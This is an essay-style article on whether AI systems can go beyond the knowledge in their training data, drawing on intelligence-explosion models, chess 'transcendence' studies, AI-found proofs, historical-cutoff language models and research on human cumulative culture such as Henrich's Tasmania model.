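# Human scientific progress as a precedent for AI exceeding the knowledge in its training data

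## The argument from human history

The argument from human history concerns whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can discover things that no human knows, and how fast. Today's language models get most of their knowledge from human writing. The argument compares AI systems to people, who have come to know more with each generation without a wiser being to teach them. Some writers conclude that AI systems could likewise go beyond the knowledge in the writing they start from. Some add that a great many of them, working at once, would do so quickly.

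Humanity has gone beyond what it once knew by teaching itself. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an air conditioner, which no book or teacher could have explained in 1517. A person of that year who was shown the design could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. People had to discover such things themselves; as Yudkowsky puts it, "we didn't learn from aliens". Yet it is a common intuition that language models could never get past human knowledge because they learn from text that humans wrote. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay whose title refers to some future model in OpenAI's GPT series, describes someone suggesting this at a party. The same reasoning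 would wrongly imply that humanity could never have got past what it knew in 1517.

### How language models learn

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers, often many billions, called weights. The weights store what the model has learned, and training means changing them. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so the model that people use on Tuesday has the same weights as on Monday, however much anyone told it in between.

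Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the knowledge. The model receives a passage from its training data (the text and other records, mostly made by humans, from which it learns) and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the one that came next in the passage. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce its examples, so the target at each step is whatever the author wrote, even if it is false.

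In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human raters or from a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish good answers from bad ones, such as an experiment, a proof checker, or the result of a game. Nobody needs to have produced the right answer beforehand, which is why reinforcement learning is so prominent in debates about going beyond human knowledge.

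Developers of language models use reinforcement learning mostly in post-training, the stage after pretraining. According to a primer from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning project, this is when models learn to reason and to answer in ways people like. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course on these methods, illustrates the proportions of different kinds of learning with a 2016 comparison by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, in which learning by prediction is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning may now take a larger share of the computing for AI agents than the comparison suggests.

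### The premises

The argument runs in four premises and two conclusions.

1. Human knowledge has grown far beyond what earlier generations knew, without a superhuman teacher, meaning a source of correct answers or demonstrations better than the best humans can give.
2. A loop produced that growth. People inherit existing knowledge, make new attempts, test them, criticise one another's results and pass on what survives.
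3. Populations of AI systems can run an equivalent loop.

Therefore AI systems can come to know things that are not in their training data. This is the possibility claim.

4. The speed of the loop depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work, in a way that history lets us estimate.

The rate claim is that we can therefore estimate how fast many AI researchers would add to knowledge. An "AI researcher" here is one running copy of an AI system doing research, not a human who studies AI.

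Few people dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is a causal claim and is easier to challenge. The loop ran on human brains, which keep learning for decades. If that capacity contributed more to progress than the visible steps of science did, AI systems could follow the same steps and make little progress. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "equivalent" means in premise 3. An equivalent AI process must end each round of work with more tested knowledge than the last, and some part of the system must carry that knowledge forward. The process need not resemble a university, and the AI systems need not redesign themselves. A fixed population of AI systems that never rewrote their own code would be in roughly the same position as people in 1700, who had the same kind of minds as their grandparents but more recorded knowledge to draw on.

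A shorter argument for the possibility claim does not involve a loop. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that has seen only texts from before 1601 and must predict each planetary position in the journals of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of Mars but never found the law behind its path, which Johannes Kepler later found using Brahe's data. Gradient descent would favour whatever inside the model helped to forecast Mars, including an understanding that Brahe lacked, because what Brahe wrote down depended on where the planet was. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes the same point about the internet at large, arguing that its text is better thought of as the work of the whole universe, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard.

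Both essays claim only that human authorship sets no ceiling in principle. In practice, a model may find a shortcut for prediction. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page itself notes that language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model could learn more from Brahe's journals than he did, but it could not learn from them about a planet too faint for him to see. That would require new observations with a telescope.

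### Possibility and rate

The possibility claim can be true while the rate claim is false, and a little mathematics shows how. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and begins with an equation that economists often use for feedback of this sort:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how strongly current capability affects further growth. The same equation can describe any stock of knowledge or skill that helps produce more of itself. If the first doubling of A takes one year, the time A takes to grow roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings, depends almost entirely on r.

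| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 1/2 | takes about 1.4 times as long | about 75 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 2 | takes half as long | just under 2 years |

In every row, the system passes its starting point and keeps going, so the possibility claim holds, but the waiting time varies by a factor of more than 500. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. Ord takes this as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then, because some limit would intervene.

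*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a stagnant version of the same story, called an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and the return on an amount of thinking w grows only as log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), which is only about one part in a million higher when w is a million. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would therefore achieve only logarithmically more than one. They may still find things that no human knew, but multiplying von Neumann's output by their number would greatly overestimate what they produce.

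Yudkowsky also describes two other scenarios. In the "combustion" case, AI labour gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In the "explosion" case, a system improves its own design or acquires more hardware so fast that each gain leads to the next before anyone has built a new chip factory. The existence of human progress is compatible with all three scenarios.

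Premise 4 goes further, because it assumes that the historical record reveals the relation between researchers and results. Yudkowsky tells a cautionary tale about such records, though he says he is not arguing by analogy from it. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago produced the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. On average, each fission's neutrons led to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The margin above 1 depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood how the atoms behaved, but someone who had only a graph of the output and kept adding uranium, assuming the curve would keep its shape, would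 have had no warning. Our evidence about AI researchers is much closer to that graph than to Fermi's knowledge.

### One history, opposite conclusions

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, treats human history as evidence against a sudden rise in machine intelligence. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI's reply quotes at length, argues that a brain achieves little on its own. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges to develop their abilities. Chollet argues that civilisation, rather than the individual brain, improves itself, through books, mathematics, computers and the cooperation of billions of people. He thinks this process has long moved at a roughly linear pace. By his estimate, physics advanced about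 as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though more effort went into it. He attributes this to bottlenecks elsewhere in the system, harder communication, and the longer study new researchers need to master narrower fields. He expects AI to become part of this process as earlier tools did.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang finds the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that agrees with most of the essay, quotes him as placing recursive self-improvement at the level of human civilisation as a whole, not of individuals. This view concerns who or what improves itself and does not include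 Chollet's claim of a linear pace.

Neither essay does much to weaken the possibility claim. Chollet expects civilisation to produce AI more intelligent than a single human. A large population of AI systems doing research, sharing results and criticising one another, looks more like a civilisation than like the lone genius both essays argue against. If civilisations are what improve themselves, that is a reason to ask whether AI systems could form one or speed up ours.

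Yudkowsky replies that linear progress cannot be a law for systems that build on their own output, because world economic output has grown exponentially. He broadly grants that science has advanced linearly in recent decades and blames human bureaucracies for most of this, though he allows that physics may be running short of discoveries. I don't think the growth of output settles much, because an economy can grow by adding workers and machines as well as knowledge, and he asserts the claim about bureaucracy without testing it. He is more persuasive on the difficulty of pooling human thought. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat a team of thousands who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. This was one game, but it suggests that people who can exchange thoughts only through speech and writing combine their thinking poorly, and that machines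 with better connections need not share this limit.

Yudkowsky's central point is that human brains stayed the same throughout this progress. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* observes that people gained from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make those improvements, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be well above the human curve. The MIRI reply gives rough guesses of the effect. If AI developers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. It might be at most five times faster if today's developers instead had a thousand times the computing power.

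This is a good answer to Chollet, because a record in which brains never changed cannot show what would happen if they did. But it also weakens premise 4. If every researcher in history thought at about the same speed, history is at best evidence of what adding researchers does, and it doesn't support the figure of 50 for faster ones. Yudkowsky has to find support elsewhere, mainly in the evolution of the human brain.

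Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, draws a different lesson from human history. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) treats it as proof of what one learning algorithm can do. A single brain design, specified by a fairly small genome and never modified, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any direct connection with life on the African savannah. Since some algorithm can do this, Byrnes expects that researchers will eventually find one like it, but he doubts that language models are that algorithm. He argues that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings abilities quickly but with a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as an example of children inventing a grammatical language when they grow up without one, which he argues a language model that had never seen grammatical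 text would not do. He has also expressed this doubt through a thought experiment about AI systems sealed in a data centre for a century.

Byrnes accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3 for current AI. He expects much faster progress than Chollet does, because he thinks superintelligence will follow within about two years once a brain-like system does anything impressive. One commenter on the essay replied that weaker versions would come first and blend into existing trends, and that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

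Byrnes returned to the comparison in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), comparing a single training run with about 200 years of collective mathematics, ending in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He does not find the comparison absurd, because AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples, surpassed centuries of human progress in chess and Go within days. Language models, in his view, instead absorb existing knowledge by imitation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it slightly at the end. When a model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, mathematicians could soon follow the proof using concepts they already had. Another participant had objected that most human discoveries are also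 like this, with a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this describes small steps, and that two centuries of such steps produced mathematics no beginner could read.

Even so, the training data did not contain the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, since nobody had found one before. Whether the disproof is also the kind of growth premise 1 describes depends on what counts as going beyond existing knowledge.

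## What it means to exceed the knowledge in training data

A model can exceed the knowledge in its training data in at least four ways, which differ in how far they go beyond that data and whether they require new observations of the world. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| What the model does | Example | Does it need new observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms everyone who contributed to the data | A chess model that beats every player it imitated | No |
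| Joins facts that nobody had put together | Fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease | Not to suggest the link, but to confirm it |
| Derives unknown consequences of known facts | The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Not in mathematics |
| Learns facts that no record contains or implies | What a telescope would find in an unexplored part of the sky | Yes |

A model can outperform every contributor to its training data without extending the frontier of human knowledge, meaning what at least some living people know or some existing record contains. A chess model, for example, could beat all the players it learned from and still lose to a grandmaster. The other three ways of exceeding the training data do extend the frontier, so they matter more to the argument from human history.

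### Outperforming every contributor

A model can outperform the people it imitates by cancelling out their mistakes. Suppose five chess players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they vote, a majority picks the best move about 68% of the time. With 101 such players, the figure is about 98%.

A model that learned from these players' games can act as the vote. It learns a probability for each move, and a setting called temperature determines how it uses those probabilities to choose a move. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as the players did, including blunders. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move. If the best move has a probability of 60% and a blunder has 40%, the model plays the best move about 84% of the time at temperature 0.25, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero.

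Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this using an archive of about a billion online chess games. They trained small models to predict the next move, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, roughly an average player's rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Much of the gain came from a few positions where the right move made a big difference.

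The model capped at 1500 did no better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity, and they found that stronger players' moves vary less in common positions, so a vote among them has fewer scattered mistakes to remove. They also proved that in a simplified setting, where all the players face the same positions and contribute equally, a low temperature is necessary for the model to beat the best player. At temperature 1, the model's average score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

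In a blog post about the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) describe two players who each find the best move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one makes a bad pawn move and the other a bad knight move. Averaging the two gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 30%, so a model that samples from this average at very low temperature plays the best move nearly every time.

Voting fails when most people share the same misconception. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the cancelling of errors "denoising" and distinguish it from "selection", in which a model follows whoever knows the subject. They trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, yet the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.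 In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the model still got nearly everything right if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

The people who write most about a subject often know the most about it, as lawyers do about law. But Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that the people who talk most about a subject are sometimes the least accurate. An AI that imitates humans would answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer.

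Cunningham's model compares an imitator's error with four benchmarks: the average person's error, the error of everyone's average answer, the error of the best single person, and the error of whoever does best on each question. Denoising and selection can get an imitator past all of these except the last. To beat the best person on each question, it would need to interpolate between what different people know, start with better expectations about which patterns are likely, or use tacit knowledge, which guides people's judgments but which they can't state. For example, people can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have been aiming at something different.

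Denoising and selection never take a model beyond what people collectively know. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not. The newsletter essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* interprets their result as a better way to extract what a crowd already knows, and connects it with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view of AI as a "cultural technology".

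*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, by Gopnik and colleagues, describes language models as powerful imitation engines that help to pass on culture, and contrasts this with the innovation children show when they discover new tools and causes. In one task, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Rulers and compasses often appear together in text, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object in such tasks more reliably than the models of the time. Those models are now years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The contrast between imitation and innovation is still useful, but it becomes less sharp when a model combines what different people know.

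### Joining facts that nobody had put together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible medical treatment by reading published papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody had suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits Swanson with pioneering the idea that recombining published evidence can anticipate later findings.

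Swanson suggested the treatment without making any new observations, but somebody had to run a trial to find out whether it worked. The suggestion was still a real contribution, because a million papers make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, and a person can read only a tiny fraction of the papers. A model that has learned from most of the papers has an obvious advantage if it can identify which pairs are worth a trial.

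Abreu and colleagues tested a small version of this, which they call "generalisation". One simulated expert might know who was president of a fictional country, while another might know the name of that person's spouse. No expert knew both facts, so none could name the president's spouse. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly after standard training, and 62% when it used chain of thought (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Each question combined only two facts, and the model had practised on many similar questions, but no single expert could have given the answers.

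Scientific discoveries seem to be partly predictable from earlier literature. The models in *Hakken* (2026) learned the relations between scientific concepts that were known by 1990, 2000 or 2010, then predicted relations that scientists found later. Their performance declined for discoveries made longer after the cut-off, at about the same rate for all three dates. This may be because many later discoveries depend on others that nobody had made by the cut-off, though the result doesn't establish this.

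### Deriving unknown consequences

Knowing a set of facts is very different from knowing what follows from them. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has proved it, and in that sense mathematicians never go beyond what they start with. Yet few people would say that Euclid already knew all of modern geometry.

The unit distance conjecture is a good example. Erdős proposed in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. He based this guess on a suitably scaled square grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, so some arrangements contain far more unit distances than Erdős expected.

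Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the disproof real conceptual progress because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. Mullainathan added that the disproof still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and so differed from Einstein's breakthroughs.

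An OpenAI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 drew a stronger reaction. The conjecture concerns systems in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that no efficient method can distinguish systems where almost all the constraints can hold at once from systems where hardly any can, unless efficient methods exist for a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. By that description, the proof does much more than rearrange familiar ideas.

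Both results, like the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, are new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and neither needed an experiment. They don't show how far imitation alone can go, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. They also don't show how well models would do in sciences where the starting facts are incomplete and a valid derivation can still give a false answer.

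### Learning what no record contains or implies

Past observations don't logically imply a law of nature, since many different laws fit any finite set of measurements. A model could propose the right law from existing records, but it would need further observations to learn whether the law continues to hold. Brahe's journals, used in the thought experiment from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are a relatively easy case because each new entry gives the model another chance to correct its prediction.

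Even if the model learned the true motion of the planets, its users might not notice, because the discovery could appear in its predictions but not in its explanations. Cunningham points out that a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June should answer as an astronomer of the time would, including the astronomer's mistakes. If the user instead gave it the start of a journal entry recording where Venus was on that date, the model should fill in the position it predicted.

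A model may also find shortcuts instead of a law. In an experiment that Zhang Jiaxin describes, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

A harder test is whether a model could arrive at general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could reach the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) separately propose testing whether AI systems can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

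The records of 1911 would help a model much less than Brahe's journals would. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains that Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and that its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers attributed the drift to an undiscovered planet. A model that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have almost no error to reduce, so training would hardly push it toward a new theory of physics.

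Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general patterns in many cases, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He thinks one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that he also accepts they can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. But he thinks they can't invent a kind of explanation nobody has yet put into words. Einstein did so by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy argues that this requires simulating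 physical experience, and recommends AI systems that can act inside simulated worlds.

This is a good argument against relying on prediction errors alone, but a much weaker one for the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was bothered by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and newer field theories. Zahavy grants that a model could find that kind of conflict in the scientific literature. People have also written a great deal about what falling feels like, and Zahavy runs no experiment to show that their descriptions leave out something essential.

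The 1911 cut-off is also too late to test whether a model could come up with the crucial idea, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Einstein published it in a review article in 1907, so a model trained on the physics journals of the time would already have it, and the test would have to use text from before that year. A model given the idea would still need to do years of difficult mathematics, but that is mostly the deductive work that Zahavy thinks a model could do.

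So far, models with early cut-off dates have mostly failed at such tests. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and a thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. In most cases, it produced plausible-sounding physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

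*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights and a cut-off at the end of 1930. The cut-off is too late to test the model on relativity, but early enough to test it on computer programming. After seeing a few example programs, the model wrote some correct new ones. For instance, given code that shifted every letter five places forward, it wrote the code to shift them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples.

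These failures are weak evidence about what larger models could do. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) compared several historical models on difficult school science questions. A pre-1900 model scored 24%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Talkie scored 36%, and a small modern model scored 52%. Some of the questions cover things that people learned after the historical models' cut-off dates, but a model that does this badly on school science was unlikely to discover general relativity.

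A success would also be hard to interpret, because wrongly dated documents and later footnotes bring modern facts into old text. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that the United Nations exists. Developers can't avoid the problem by asking a modern model to pretend it is 1911, since its training data includes the later history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern model pairs of rival explanations, most of them from historical cases such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were shown and 48% when they were hidden, while guessing would score 50%. With the names hidden, it still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the formula. The test covered one fairly small model and only five cases,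 but it shows that a model's recall of a known answer can easily be mistaken for insight.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts more weight on problems that are still unsolved when the test begins. The unit distance conjecture and the Unique Games Conjecture were both unsolved, so no model could have memorised the answer. There is no equally clear example yet of a model inventing a fundamental physical theory.

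### Byrnes's stricter criterion

Byrnes would not count all of this as going beyond the training data. By his criterion, a result has not left the data "in the sense that matters" if someone else can read and immediately understand it, even if nobody knew it before. He compares such results to imagining a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits, a scene that is new but easy to picture. By contrast, someone who has never studied linear algebra needs days or weeks to learn it from a textbook.

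The chess models clearly fail this criterion. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease also fails, because a doctor could understand it in a minute, even though the treatment was new and helped people. Going by Byrnes's comments, the unit distance disproof fails too. The Unique Games proof is harder to classify, because even specialists may need time to understand a completely new construction.

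Byrnes's criterion gives stranger results for human science. Greek geometers described ellipses about 1,800 years before Kepler, so an astronomer in 1609 could quickly understand the claim that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Galileo's discovery of four moons around Jupiter was even easier to understand. By this criterion, neither discovery went beyond existing knowledge, yet no earlier record contained or implied the moons' existence. General relativity does meet the criterion for most physicists of 1915, who had to learn unfamiliar geometry to follow it. Mathematicians who already knew that geometry had less to learn, so whether a theory meets the criterion depends on the reader.

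Byrnes's criterion therefore measures how many new concepts a reader must learn, rather than whether a result is new knowledge. This still matters for his main concern, whether AI systems could build something like linear algebra from nothing. But he accepts that small steps can add up to such mathematics, so a better test would let AI systems build on their own results for a long time, without people explaining or reorganising the work. It would then measure how much a human expert would have to study to catch up.

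## How human knowledge accumulates across generations

Small steps add up to something like linear algebra only if each generation keeps the steps of the last. Researchers use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and skill that build up in this way beyond what one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from slipping back. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that people keep the better modifications and drop the worse ones, so they often inherit more than any single generation could have produced.

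In cumulative culture, beneficial changes build up over time. Individual learning, by contrast, is lost when the learner dies, and a tradition can last for centuries without improving. Chimpanzees and orangutans have traditions, but *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes the build-up of beneficial changes as a key difference between humans and other animals. A skill that someone can learn only from others is not necessarily cumulative. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, researchers asked 40 four-year-olds to build something very tall. The children did not think of making a tripod, though they could make one after an adult showed them how. An adult could probably invent the tripod alone, so it may not be cumulative culture for adults.

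The minimum requirements for cumulative culture are low. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) proposed core criteria for it in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*. *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory* (Dalmaijer, 2022) lists these as variation, social transmission, better performance, and repetition over generations. Homing pigeons seem to meet them. When experimenters repeatedly replaced the experienced bird in a pair with a naive one, the pairs' routes home became more direct. Dalmaijer got a similar result with simulated navigators that could not compare routes. But this kind of improvement is limited, because no route can be shorter than a straight line. Human culture also combines inventions from separate lines of development, which creates new things to improve. Premise 1 depends on this open-ended kind of accumulation.

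### What one intelligent person can reinvent

In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stranded explorers to show how much people depend on knowledge inherited from earlier generations. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers later found the plant and ground it into flour themselves. But they did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

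Sir John Franklin's expedition met a similar end in the Canadian Arctic, where ice trapped its two ships in 1846. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families fed and clothed themselves. Cleverness alone probably can't get an isolated person through an Arctic winter, as Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. It helps to know how to hunt seals and make clothing from skins.

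These were not controlled experiments. The explorers were exhausted and often ill, and 129 sailors needed far more food than a small Inuit band. The explorers also had only months to learn what local people had worked out over many generations. Still, the local people had the same kind of brains, so the knowledge they had inherited must explain much of the difference.

### Henrich's model of gain and loss

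Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models mathematically how such an inheritance grows or shrinks. In the model, N people differ in a skill such as making fishing nets. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the curve peaks at a and has spread β, the average person's skill is a + 0.577β. The best of the N people has an expected skill of a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected gap between the best person and the average is therefore β ln N.

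Everyone in the next generation tries to copy that best person. Copying is difficult, so the most common result falls short of the original by α. Results also vary, again with spread β, and a few learners do better than the person they copied, through a lucky mistake or an experiment. This variation puts the average result 0.577β above the most common one, so the average learner is α − 0.577β below the best person.

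The change in average skill, Δz, is the gain from choosing the best person minus the average loss in copying:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which gives a break-even population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, the break-even population is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. For a harder skill with α/β = 9, it is e^8.423, or about 4,550. The table shows how much each skill changes per generation, in units of β, at several population sizes.

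| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 800 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 4,550 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 45,500 | +4.3 | +2.3 |

Differences between learners help the population here because they give the next generation more results to choose from. If everyone made the same mistake, there would be no unusually good result to copy, and skill would decline no matter how large the population was.

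Having more learners helps only because the most skilled member of a larger group is likely to be more skilled. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, people become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra β of skill, so raising the best person's expected skill by one β takes 2.7 times as many people. Doubling the population adds 0.69β to the change per generation, whatever its starting size. Henrich found a similar pattern with a logistic distribution, whose upper tail thins at the same rate. If exceptional people were more common than these distributions imply, adding learners would help more.

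The logarithm applies to the rate of improvement, so a fixed population above break-even keeps improving. In Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", by contrast, total returns grow only as the logarithm of effort. In practice, skills probably become harder to copy as they improve, so α would rise until the population only breaks even. A larger population would then stop improving at a higher skill level.

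### Did Tasmania lose its tools because its population was too small?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and various nets. Archaeologists also have evidence that Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago, there were fifteen. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

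Henrich argues that isolation left Tasmanians with too few people to learn from. He starts with an estimated population of 4,000, assumes that men and women learned different skills, leaves out children and older adults, and arrives at about 800 learners for a given skill. With that many, the easier skill in the table improves slightly while the harder one declines. This roughly fits the record, since Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared. But nobody has measured α or β for either craft, so the model shows only that such a loss could happen.

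The cold climate is a less convincing explanation. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate but still made bone-tipped arrows, in a 14-step process with seven tools. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject Henrich's account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, made shell necklaces and performed a rich repertoire of songs and dances, all of which were probably harder to learn than making bone points, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills should disappear first. Vaesen and colleagues also describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy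 canoes, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

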